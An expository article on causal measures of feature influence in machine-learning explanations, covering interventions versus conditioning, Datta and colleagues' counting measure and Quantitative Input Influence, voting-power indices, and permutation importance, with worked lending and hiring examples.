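# Causal measures of feature influence in machine-learning explanations

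## What it means for a feature to influence a model's output

A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a score or a decision. A bank's model may take an applicant's income, age and debts and return the probability that she will repay a loan. An influence measure gives each feature a number for its effect on the output. For a causal influence measure, an analyst finds this number by changing the feature, running the model again and recording how the output responds. By contrast, an analyst can compute correlation coefficients and other statistics of association from a table of past inputs and outputs without running the model.

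Much of the interest in causal measures of feature influence came from decisions about people. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, considered credit, hiring and predictive policing. A person turned down for a job may want to know which inputs counted against him, and an oversight agency may want to know whether race or gender did. Many later methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, saw the Shapley value becoming the default approach, but also found that methods with the same claim to mathematical uniqueness gave the same input very different attributions. Part of that disagreement is about what counts as changing a feature, which has to be settled before choosing a formula.

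### The model and the questions about it

A model is a function f that takes features X₁, …, Xₙ and returns an output Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ). Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from case to case, and small letters stand for particular values. For example, if X₁ is income, x₁ is the income of one applicant. P is the probability distribution of the features among the people the model is used on, and E[Y] is the average output over that distribution. Y is the model's output, which may differ from the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, a model that predicts loan repayment has an output for every applicant, including those who never receive a loan and so have nothing to repay.

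The measures need only black-box access to f. Datta and colleagues take the phrase from software testing, where it means complete control of the inputs and a full view of the outputs. They also assume that the analyst knows the dataset on which the system operates. An outsider probing a commercial web service can usually set only some of the inputs, sees only some of the outputs and knows little about the other users. An analyst with full access has more control than almost any medical researcher, because she can run the same applicant through the model a thousand times, changing one field each time and keeping everything else the same.

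How she should use that freedom depends on whether she is asking about one decision or about the model as a whole. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) gives the usual terms: a local explanation concerns an individual prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over the entire dataset. In the policing example of Datta and colleagues, a man whom the police visit because an algorithm listed him asks a local question, and an agency that wants to know how race affects the list asks a global one. The local and global answers can differ. A lending model might base nearly all its refusals on low income but refuse one applicant because somebody mistyped her date of birth. Date of birth then decides that applicant's case, although its global influence is negligible.

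### Why correlation with the output is not enough

Datta and colleagues also give the standard illustration, in which a moving company uses a model to help choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which of them the model uses matters under US discrimination law, because an employer who selects on lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

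Suppose that a hiring model uses only lifting ability and hires exactly those applicants who can lift the required weight. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women can lift it. Gender predicts the decision well, since men are hired three times as often, but replacing every woman's gender field with a random value changes nobody's result. If an analyst instead replaces each woman's lifting record with that of a randomly chosen applicant, a woman's chance of being hired rises from 20% to 40%.

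Merrick and Taly reversed the case. In their version, 10% of applicants are women who cannot lift, 40% are men who cannot and 50% are men who can. One of their two models hires every man and no woman. It therefore hires all the good lifters and 80% of the other applicants, so lifting ability looks like an advantage even though the model doesn't use it. In these examples, correlation makes a model that selects on strength appear to select on gender, and vice versa.

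Datta and colleagues tested this on real data. They trained four kinds of classifier on two datasets, one on income and one on arrests, with and without gender as an input. Removing gender reduced the causal measure to zero in all eight pairs, as it must, because a function cannot respond to an input it does not have. The more informative result is that the correlation between gender and the output never changed by more than 0.013, and rose in two pairs. Their measure of the gap in outcomes between the sexes changed more, but in both directions. For the decision tree on the income data, it rose from 0.302 to 0.377 when gender was removed.

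The association remains because other features carry the same information. A proxy is a feature that is correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A model with good proxies for gender can treat men and women very differently without receiving gender as an input. Zero influence for the gender field is therefore not enough to show that the model is free of discrimination.

### Observing a value and setting it

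The general problem is older than machine learning. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain it with ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather increases both. Crime is lower on days with low sales, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce it. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a certain value, such as days with low sales, without changing anything. An intervention, such as closing the shops, sets the variable to a chosen or random value, whatever its usual causes would have made it.

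Probability theory has a notation for conditioning and none for intervening, so the computer scientist Judea Pearl added one. P(Y = y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to be x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have if X were x in every case. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the do-operator through a system of equations, one for each variable, each giving the process that fixes its value. For the ice cream story the system is

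temperature = f_Z(u_Z)
sales = f_X(temperature, u_X)
crime = f_Y(temperature, u_Y)

where each u stands for all the influences that the model leaves unexplained. Closing the shops deletes the second equation and puts "sales = 0" in its place. The third equation stays as it was and does not mention sales, so crime does not change.

A causal graph presents the same information visually, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. An intervention removes all arrows that point into the variable it sets. In Pearl's account, leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means there is no direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for an effect of unknown size. Temperature has arrows to both sales and crime. This is confounding, in which a common cause produces an association between two variables that is not an effect of one on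 the other. Pearl argues that no statistic computed from observed data can detect confounding by itself, because the same data can arise from different graphs. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, start from the same premise that learning the consequences of interventions requires more assumptions than analyzing associations does.

Where the graph is known and the common cause Z is among the measured variables, the correction is a change of weights:

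P(y | X = x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)
P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Both sums run over the values z. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the second line, the adjustment formula, to a drug that 350 of 700 patients chose to take. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% and 69% did. But most of the patients who took the drug were women, who recovered less often with or without it, so the overall recovery rates are 78% for patients who took the drug and 83% for those who didn't, which makes the drug look harmful. Weighting the rates for men and women by each group's share of all patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

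The same change of weights separates the two ways of asking about a feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider an output Y that depends on X₁, X₂ and X₃, which share a common cause Z. One may think of income, education and neighbourhood, all shaped by the wealth of an applicant's parents. When Y is the output of a model f, the two expectations are

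E[Y | X₁ = x₁] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₂, x₃ | x₁)
E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₂, x₃)

with sums over all pairs of values of X₂ and X₃, or integrals if the features are continuous. In the first line a high income brings with it the education and neighbourhood that usually go with high incomes, and the average output may rise on their account alone. In the second, the income field takes the value x₁ while the other two keep the distribution they have in the whole population. The intervention breaks the tie between X₁ and the other features, but X₂ and X₃ stay correlated with each other as before. Nobody has to measure Z, because every route from X₁ back through Z to the output passes through X₂ or X₃, and the sum already accounts for those.

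### Two coins that always agree

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example with two binary features that are always equal. Both are 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. Model A outputs the first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and Model B outputs the second.

Model A's average output is 1/2. Observing that the second coin is 1 reveals that the first is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. But setting the second input to 1 gives no information about the first, which is still 1 with probability 1/2, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

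| Expected output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second coin observed to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input set to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| First input set to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two models give the same output on every input that ever occurs, so an analyst cannot tell them apart using ordinary records, however many she has. With black-box access, she can do so with one query, because on the input (1, 0) model A returns 1 and model B returns 0. However, this input describes a pair of coins that does not exist.

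### The program and the world

So far, intervening on a feature has meant changing the value entered into the model. Janzing and colleagues insist on this reading and distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. Normally the two match, because an applicant's actual income determines the number in the income field. An intervention breaks that link by setting the number directly, without changing the applicant. The causal graph inside the program is then trivial, with an arrow from every input to the output and no arrows among the inputs, so the analyst does not need to know what causes what outside the program.

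This convenience holds only for features that are inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, but an analyst may want to talk about shapes and objects. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, address this by learning a causal graph over interpretable features and the model's predictions. The graph can separate possible causes of a prediction from features that may be associated with it only through confounding, but learning it means the analyst must again infer causes from observed data.

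In the world, features can cause one another, and the predicted outcome can cause them too. A disease causes a patient's symptoms, but in a model that diagnoses the disease from those symptoms, the symptoms cause the output. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. The paper also proves that an input has a nonzero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, the independences in the data match those of the causal graph, no relevant variable is unobserved, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. These conditions are hard to meet. The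 diagnostic model violates the last one because symptoms are effects of the disease, and a drowning model without temperature among its inputs leaves a relevant variable unobserved.

Some researchers think explanations should also cover causes outside the program. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, decline to separate inputs from real features because people explain events by their causes, including remote ones. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals that in effect uses only the temperature, which is influenced by the season. If an autumn day and a winter day are both 13 degrees Celsius, an explanation confined to the program is the same for both predictions. It leaves out that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn, which a person would probably mention.

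Their algebra shows how much the two readings differ. Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, where x₁ is season and x₂ is temperature, both measured so that their averages are zero, and let the expected temperature in season x₁ be αx₁. Setting the season input to x₁ leaves the expected output at zero, because the program ignores that input. Setting the season itself changes the expected output to αβx₁, because the temperature changes with the season. This second result depends on season causing temperature. If X₂ caused X₁, or a third factor caused both, the features could have exactly the same distribution, but intervening on X₁ would not change X₂ or the output. We can find out what the program does with an input by querying the model, but to determine the effect of the season we need a causal graph, which has to be justified on other grounds.

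*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) combines the two systems in one diagram by adding the model's prediction as a variable to a causal model of the world. An analyst can then calculate the total effect on the prediction of changing a feature, with all downstream features changing too, or the effect when the other features keep their original values.

The choice between these depends on the person's goal. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model reads the gender field is asking how the program works. A rejected applicant who wonders whether another year of schooling would help needs to consider its effects in the world, since it may also change her occupation and income before she applies again.

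## Counting how often changing a feature changes the decision

Two of the researchers behind the moving-company example had published a simpler measure a year earlier, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015). The measure uses a table of people and the decisions they received, such as loan applicants marked "approved" or "refused". To find the influence of one feature, an analyst counts how often pairs of people who are identical in every other feature received different decisions.

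Let a be one profile, meaning one combination of feature values, and let v(a) be the decision on it, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. B is the set of profiles in the table. The expression (a₋ᵢ, b) stands for profile a with feature i set to the value b and everything else unchanged. The influence of feature i is

χᵢ = Σ Σ |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|

where the first sum runs over all profiles a in B, and the second over all values b for which the altered profile is also in B. Each term is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing χᵢ by the number of profiles gives the average number of alternative values that would reverse the decision on a profile picked at random.

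The analyst finds the altered case among the records instead of running the model on it. If the decision depends only on the recorded features, the model would return the same answer the records show. But if the model also receives a feature that the records omit, such as postcode, two people who look alike except for their income may live in different places, and comparing them no longer isolates the effect of income.

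Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job (a₁ = 1) and no earlier default (a₂ = 1), and refuses everyone else. This is the rule "a₁ AND a₂", and applicants can have four possible profiles.

| Profile (a₁, a₂) | Decision | Decision after changing a₁ | Decision after changing a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

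Changing a₁ alters the decision in two rows, (0, 1) and (1, 1), so χ₁ = 2. The same count for a₂ gives χ₂ = 2. The top row adds nothing to either count, because meeting only one condition does not change the decision for an applicant who fails both.

### Pivotal voters and pivotal features

The count comes from the study of voting power. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and none can do so alone, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%. A voter is pivotal if, given the others' votes, the proposal passes with her support and fails without it. Voting theorists call this situation a swing. In this council, each member has a swing in two of the four ways the other two can vote.

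*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces concern about voting power to Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that large states would have too much power if their representatives voted as blocs. Felsenthal and Machover credit the first scientific treatment to Lionel Penrose in 1946. Few people noticed it, and in 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it while American courts were working out what "one person, one vote" required. Banzhaf counted the voting combinations in which a voter could affect the result, and said that he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he could not justify giving every combination the same weight. The objection also applies to χ, because a profile shared by thousands of applicants counts no more than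 one that only a single applicant has. Datta and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, which multiplies each profile's terms by a weight such as the number of people who have that profile.

Classification can be treated as voting, with each two-valued feature as a voter, the value 1 as a yes vote and the decision as the outcome. If the table contains every possible profile, χ then matches the raw Banzhaf index, which is the number of a voter's swings, except that χ counts each swing twice, once from either side. Each feature in the AND rule therefore has one swing and an influence of 2. Napel's formula for the index also keeps the signs of the differences v(with i) − v(without i) when adding them up. None of these differences is negative, because voting theorists assume that an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal.

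A classifier can break that assumption. For example, a tax office might flag a return when exactly one of two boxes is ticked. Ticking the first box causes a flag if the second is empty and prevents one if the second is ticked, so the signed differences are +1 and −1 and sum to zero. χ takes absolute values and gives each box an influence of 4, the highest possible score on four profiles. However, χ doesn't show the direction of an influence, so income gets the same score whether a high income helps applicants or hurts them.

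Felsenthal and Machover also separate power as influence over the outcome from power as a share of a fixed prize. The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, which applies the Shapley value to voting, measures a share: it gives each member of a three-person committee one third, whether the committee needs a majority or unanimity. By the swing count, a member has two swings under majority rule and only one under unanimity. Likewise, if a lender asks for any two of three conditions, each condition has an influence of 4, and if the lender insists on all three, each has an influence of 2. The influences of the features don't have to add up to any fixed total. (Later measures use the Banzhaf index to share out joint effects, and a related idea, responsibility, gives partial credit to a feature that matters only after others have changed.)

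### Three reasonable axioms that force every influence to zero

Many other formulas would also give high scores to features that change decisions. Datta and colleagues argue for theirs by listing properties, or axioms, that an influence measure should have and asking which formulas satisfy all of them. They start with three axioms familiar from game theory.

Symmetry requires that each feature's influence stay the same when we renumber the features or rename a feature's values, for example by swapping "male" and "female" throughout the table. The dummy axiom gives zero influence to any feature that never changes a decision. Feature i is a dummy if v(a) = v(a₋ᵢ, b) for every profile a in the table and every altered profile (a₋ᵢ, b) that is also there. Additivity requires that if we add two classifiers' outputs profile by profile, a feature's influence on the sum equals the sum of its influences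 on the two classifiers.

The only measure that satisfies the symmetry, additivity and dummy axioms gives every feature an influence of zero. Three imaginary lenders, P, Q and R, show why. P approves only the profile (1, 0), Q approves only (1, 1), and R approves both. Swapping the names of a₂'s values turns P into Q, so by symmetry a₂ has the same influence, c, on both lenders. R's decisions are the sum of P's and Q's, so by additivity a₂'s influence on R is 2c. But R approves everyone with a₁ = 1 and ignores a₂, so a₂ is a dummy for R and its influence must be zero. Therefore c = 0. Q's rule is a₁ AND a₂, so the axioms give a₂ no influence on a rule that depends on it.

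The general proof works the same way. Any classifier with outputs 0 and 1 is a sum of classifiers that each approve a single profile. Renaming values turns any one of these into any other, so feature i has the same influence c on all of them. Now suppose a classifier approves exactly the profiles with one particular set of values for the other features, whatever the value of i. If i has k possible values, this classifier is a sum of k single-profile classifiers, so i's influence on it is kc. Since i is a dummy here, kc = 0. Therefore c = 0, and i has no influence on any classifier.

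This result does not apply to the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index because they count the effect of a voter joining a group but not the effect of her leaving it. Datta and colleagues show that these two effects always add up to zero. A feature like gender has no value that naturally corresponds to a voter's absence, so a symmetric measure has to include changes in both directions, and if the measure is additive, those changes cancel out.

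One solution is to measure the influence of setting feature i to a single value b, defined as the average of v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a) over all profiles. Under the AND rule, setting a₁ to 1 raises the approval rate from 1/4 to 1/2, an influence of +1/4, and setting it to 0 lowers the rate to zero, an influence of −1/4. Datta and colleagues prove that versions of the three axioms adapted to single values determine this formula up to a constant factor. The sign of the influence also shows the direction of the effect, which χ discards.

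### Pooling records instead of adding decisions

For the influence of a whole feature, Datta and colleagues keep symmetry and the dummy axiom and replace additivity with a property they call disjoint union. Let W be the set of approved profiles, L the set of refused ones, and φᵢ(W, L) the influence of feature i in the table they form. If L₁ and L₂ have no profile in common, then

φᵢ(W, L₁ ∪ L₂) = φᵢ(W, L₁) + φᵢ(W, L₂)

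and the same holds when the approved profiles are split instead. Two branches of a bank might hold the same approved profiles and different refused ones. Pooling their tables must then add up the influences found in each. The difference from additivity is that pooling never changes a decision. When we added P's outputs to Q's, the profile (1, 0), which Q refuses, became an approval.

With this replacement, χ is the only measure left, apart from a constant factor. The proof runs as follows.

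1. Sort the profiles into groups whose members agree on everything except feature i. By disjoint union, φᵢ(W, L) is the sum of the influences in all the smaller tables that combine the approved profiles of one group with the refused profiles of one group, possibly the same one.
2. If the two groups are different, no approved profile in the small table differs from a refused one in feature i alone. Feature i is then a dummy, and the table contributes nothing.
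3. Within a single group only feature i varies. Since renaming values makes no difference, the influence can depend only on the number w of approved profiles and the number l of refused ones. Call it g(w, l).
4. The dummy axiom makes g zero when w or l is zero, and disjoint union gives g(x + y, l) = g(x, l) + g(y, l), with the same rule for l. Splitting off one profile at a time leads to g(w, l) = w · l · g(1, 1).
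5. The influence of i is therefore a constant times the number of approved–refused pairs that differ only in i. χᵢ is twice that number. Because renumbering the features makes no difference, the constant is the same for all of them.

For example, suppose age comes in three bands, and of three profiles that differ only in age, two are approved and one is refused. This group has 2 × 1 = 2 pairs with different decisions. Each pair counts twice, so the group adds 4 to the influence of age. The published proofs assume that the table contains every possible profile. Datta and colleagues say that the results extend to incomplete tables, though not always easily.

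How strongly this supports χ depends on one's view of the axioms, and symmetry has a drawback. Under symmetry, renaming values changes nothing, so their order can't matter either, and moving an applicant up one income band counts the same as moving her up nine. The count also depends on how finely the data are recorded. Suppose a lender approves the upper half of all incomes. With two income bands, each profile has one alternative value that reverses the decision. With ten bands it has five, so the influence of income per profile is five times as high under the same policy. An auditor comparing income in ten bands with gender in two categories would overrate income for this reason alone. A probabilistic version in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by picking a profile at random and redrawing feature i from its distribution among people who match on everything else. If the income bands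 are equally common, the decision then changes half the time, regardless of the number of bands.

### Weights in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves if the total reaches a threshold q. Because its weights are visible, we can use it to check whether χ gives sensible answers. Datta and colleagues let each feature range over the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely and independent of the other features, and replace the sums in χ with integrals. The influence of feature i is then the probability that the decision changes when we pick a profile at random and replace its value of i with another random number between 0 and 1.

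They prove that a feature with a larger weight in absolute value never has less influence than a feature with a smaller one. For positive weights, the proof matches all the cases in which the feature with the smaller weight is pivotal with cases of the same total volume in which the other feature is pivotal. It does this by rearranging the two features' values and the replacement value.

Raising a feature's weight can lower its influence, even when the classifier has only one feature. If the weight w is larger than q, the classifier approves whenever x ≥ q/w. The decision changes if the old and new values fall on different sides of this cutoff, so the influence is 2(q/w)(1 − q/w). With q = 1, a weight of 1.25 puts the cutoff at 0.8 and gives an influence of 0.32. A weight of 2 moves the cutoff to 0.5 and gives the maximum influence, 0.5. The influence falls to 0.375 at a weight of 4 and to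 0.18 at a weight of 10, where the classifier approves nine applicants in ten and a new value seldom changes the decision.

The ranking theorem compares two features of the same model, while this example compares one feature across models. If the influence of income falls after a bank retrains its model, an auditor can't conclude that the new model gives income less weight, because it may give income more weight and refuse fewer people.

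### A controlled test of Google's advertisements

Datta and colleagues tried the measure on Google's advertising system, whose workings they couldn't see. Google let users state their gender, age and language on a settings page and used the answers to choose ads. Two genders, three age bands and two languages gave twelve possible profiles. A program opened twelve fresh browsers at a time, gave each a randomly assigned profile, loaded the BBC's news page ten times in each and recorded the ads. A hundred rounds produced 1,200 simulated users and 32,451 ads, 763 of them distinct. To reduce noise, the researchers analyzed only the 55 ads that had appeared more than 100 times.

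The output here is a list of 55 numbers for each profile, so |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)| cannot be used directly. Datta and colleagues replaced it with a distance based on the cosine of the angle between two lists. This distance is 0 when two profiles receive the same mix of ads. The overall influences were 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language, and they concluded that none of the three strongly influenced the ads as a whole.

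They then measured influence on each ad separately, using ordinary differences in how often each profile saw the ad. The highest score was 0.167, for the influence of language on a Spanish-language ad that only the browsers set to Spanish received. The highest scores for gender and age on any ad were 0.07 and 0.066. The score of 0.167 makes sense if we express each ad's displays as shares that add up to 1 over the twelve profiles. When an ad goes only to Spanish profiles, the differences between matching Spanish and English profiles also add up to 1. The measure counts each difference twice and divides by twelve, which gives 2/12, or 0.167. This is the highest score a feature with two values can get on a single ad. The overall figures use a different distance and aren't on the same scale.

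The lower scores are harder to interpret because the paper reports no significance test. Under the same interpretation, an ad shown 100 times regardless of profile would score about 0.03 for gender on average, because random displays don't spread evenly across twelve profiles. The 55 ads averaged 0.032 for gender and 0.033 for language. Chance scores should be lower for ads with more displays, but random variation could still explain much of those averages.

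All the browsers ran on the same machine, random assignment kept other differences from lining up with the settings, and the data included all of each profile's neighbours. A difference too large for chance must therefore come from the settings, even though nobody outside Google knows how the system chooses ads. Anybody would have predicted the one clear finding, so it is a good check on the method but adds little to what we know about Google. Datta and colleagues call the results "illustrative rather than informative". The experiment counted ads shown but could not count clicks, because its users weren't real. It also varied only three settings in browsers without a history, so it can't show how much those settings matter for people whose past browsing gives advertisers much more information.

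### Records with no neighbours

An experimenter can create all twelve profiles, but a bank's records contain only the people who applied. If every applicant to the lender with the AND rule either has a job and a clean record or has no job and has defaulted, the profiles (0, 1) and (1, 0) disappear from the table. The two remaining profiles differ in both features, so there is no pair that differs in only one. Both influences therefore fall from 2 to 0, although the lender's rule has not changed.

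On these two profiles, the AND rule gives the same decisions as models A and B from the two-coin example, so no formula could distinguish the three rules from this table alone. With all four profiles, χ distinguishes them. Model A's influences are 4 and 0, and model B's are 0 and 4.

The failure is dangerous because χ returns zero, the same score it gives a feature that really has no effect. This follows from the dummy axiom, under which a feature is a dummy if none of the altered profiles in the table has a different decision. When the table has no altered profiles, every feature meets that condition, so any other measure that satisfied the axiom in this form would also return zero.

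Records may lack neighbours because the features are strongly correlated or because there are many features. Twenty yes-or-no features allow over a million profiles. If a thousand records were spread evenly and independently over these profiles, we would expect only about ten pairs to differ in exactly one feature, or half a pair for each feature. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, found an extreme case in 12,156 greyscale photographs of happy and sad faces, where each of the 48 × 48 pixels is a feature. No two pictures differ in just one pixel, so the 2015 measure gives all 2,304 pixels an influence of zero. Sliwinski and colleagues add that in many kinds of data, changing a single feature is very unlikely to change the classification anyway.

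Datta and colleagues named this gap as the next thing to work on. Sliwinski and colleagues responded with a measure that needs no neighbouring points. They also point out that an analyst with black-box access can query the model first and add the answers to the table. She need not query every profile, since random sampling approximates χ well for yes-or-no decisions. For the lender, two queries would bring both influences back to 2, but they would involve kinds of applicant who never apply. With medical records, Sliwinski and colleagues note, the analyst might end up querying the classifier about pregnant men.

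## Replacing one input with a random value

If no two applicants in the records differ in just one feature, an analyst with access to the model can create the missing case herself. In their 2016 paper, Datta and colleagues built a measure on this idea and called it Quantitative Input Influence (QII). The analyst takes one person's features, replaces a single one with a value drawn at random from the population, and runs the model again. The influence of the feature is the resulting change in some property of the model's behaviour, which they call the quantity of interest:

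ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

X is a randomly chosen person, U is a donor chosen independently, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same person with their value for feature i replaced by the donor's. Q is the quantity of interest, such as the approval rate. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the model on the real inputs and calculate Q.
2. Give each person a random donor from the same dataset, copy the donor's value of feature i and leave everything else alone.
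3. Run the model on the altered inputs and calculate Q again.
4. Subtract the new value of Q from the old one.

The donor's value is independent of the person's other features, so copying it breaks any correlation between them. Each value also appears as often as it does in the population, so recording income in ten bands instead of two does not inflate the score, although it did inflate the 2015 count χ. The probabilistic version of χ also redrew a feature, but only from people who matched on every other feature, and the data often contain no such people.

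The lender requires a job and a clean record. Suppose half the applicants have both and half have neither. χ was zero for both features on this data. If we redraw the job field, an applicant who has both keeps a job half the time and is otherwise refused. An applicant who has neither is refused either way because of the default. The approval rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the job field's influence is 1/4. The clean record has the same influence. To calculate these values, the analyst has to run the model on employed defaulters, who never apply.

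### One person, a group, or a gap between groups

For a single applicant x, the quantity of interest can be the classifier's decision c(x), which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The influence of feature i is then c(x) minus the probability of approval after redrawing i at random. An applicant with a job and a clean record is approved, but would be approved only half the time if her job status were redrawn, so the influence of her job is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A positive score means that her actual value makes approval more likely than a random one would.

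To measure whether a feature mattered to a person's classification, regardless of the outcome, Datta and colleagues use the probability that replacing the feature's value with a random one changes that classification. This is the probability that the feature is pivotal for that person, in the sense used for voters. Their general measure of a feature's importance for outcomes is the average of this probability over the whole population, called the average QII.

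For a group, the quantity measured is its approval rate. In the moving-company example, 20% of women get the job, and redrawing their lifting records at random raises this to 40%. The influence of lifting ability on women's hiring is therefore 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20.

An oversight agency may care more about the difference between groups. US employment practice has an "80% rule", under which the selection rate in a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate among other people. That ratio becomes unstable when a model approves very few people, so Datta and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two approval rates. They assign people to groups by their original features, so a woman still counts as a woman after the analyst redraws her gender field. If a model hires 60% of men and 20% of women based only on lifting ability, the gap is 0.40. Redrawing gender leaves the gap unchanged,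 so gender has an influence of 0 on it. Redrawing lifting ability gives everyone a 40% chance of being hired and closes the gap, so lifting ability has an influence of 0.40.

Whether a feature appears to matter can depend on the quantity chosen. The table compares three rules on the lender's applicants. Half of the applicants have a job and a clean record, and the other half have neither.

| Lender approves | Influence of job on the approval rate | Chance that redrawing job changes a decision |
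|---|---|---|
| Job and clean record | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Job only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 0 |

The lender who looks only at jobs is model A from the two-coin example. The job field decides every case, but redrawing it changes who has a job, not how many people do. The approval rate therefore stays at 1/2, and the job field's influence on that rate is zero. An auditor who reads "zero influence" in a report needs to know which quantity the influence was on.

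### The general scheme and the fixed reference person

Datta and colleagues present QII as a family of measures. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, an intervention distribution from which to draw replacement values, and a difference measure. The difference measure is subtraction when the quantity is a number, but must be a distance between distributions when, for example, the classifier's output is itself random. If the analyst changes several inputs together, she also chooses an aggregation rule to divide their joint effect among them.

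An analyst can take all the replacement values from one fixed person, x₀, instead of from people drawn at random. The measure then gives the influence of differing from x₀. Datta and colleagues suggest this for questions such as why A got a different decision from B. In that case, the quantity of interest is A's decision, and the replacement values come from B.

Suppose the lender refuses Anna, who has a clean record but no job. If the reference is Ben, who has a clean record and a job, copying his job field gets her approved, so the influence of her job status is 0 − 1 = −1. If the reference is Carl, who has no job either, copying his field changes nothing and the influence is 0. Both are correct answers to different questions. For a single person's decision, replacing the input with a randomly chosen person's value gives the average of these comparisons over everyone in the population.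 This average requires no argument about who counts as normal, but it doesn't explain why Anna was treated differently from Ben.

### Older measures that use an independent draw

Scrambling one variable to see what changes dates back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman used it in *Random Forests* on models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the records, and the left-out records serve as test cases. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among the left-out records, ran them through the trees again and reported the percentage rise in wrong classifications, a measure called permutation importance. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling affects the inputs in nearly the same way as copying values from randomly chosen records.

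One of Breiman's datasets contained the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, and the forest classified each member as a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 2 had the highest permutation importance and variable 8 came next, but a forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%. The two variables carry some of the same information. Breiman explains that if two variables are identical, the trees pick each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, yet a forest that already has one gains nothing from the other. Permutation importance therefore measures how much an existing model relies on a variable. Neither it nor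 QII measures how well a new model would do without that variable.

Permutation importance measures lost accuracy, so it needs the true answers, while QII needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a model approves loans according to the toss of a fair coin. On average it is right half the time, both before and after we shuffle the toss results among applicants, so the coin's permutation importance is zero. Its average QII is 1/2, because replacing an applicant's toss with a random one changes the decision half the time. An engineer choosing variables may only need to know that the coin doesn't help predict repayment, but a refused applicant would want to know that it decided her case.

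In 2003, Breiman and Cutler decided that the error count Breiman had been using was too volatile with many variables, according to *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistics software. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, came to the random draw from causal graphs. They wanted to measure the strength of a single arrow, and they pictured the arrow from X to Y as a wire. To measure it, we cut the wire and feed the open end with random values of X that have the usual frequencies but no connection to the actual X. They choose those frequencies because someone standing at the cut could observe nothing else. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution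 of all the variables before the cut and the distribution after it. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, this is

C = Σ P(x, y, z) · log [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′) ]

where the outer sum runs over all combinations of values and the inner sum over the replacement values x′. The fraction compares how probable the actual outcome was with the wire intact and with the wire cut. C is the average of its logarithm, and it is zero only if cutting the wire makes no difference.

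One example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who ask for it more than younger people do. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The strength of the arrow is how much this would change infections.

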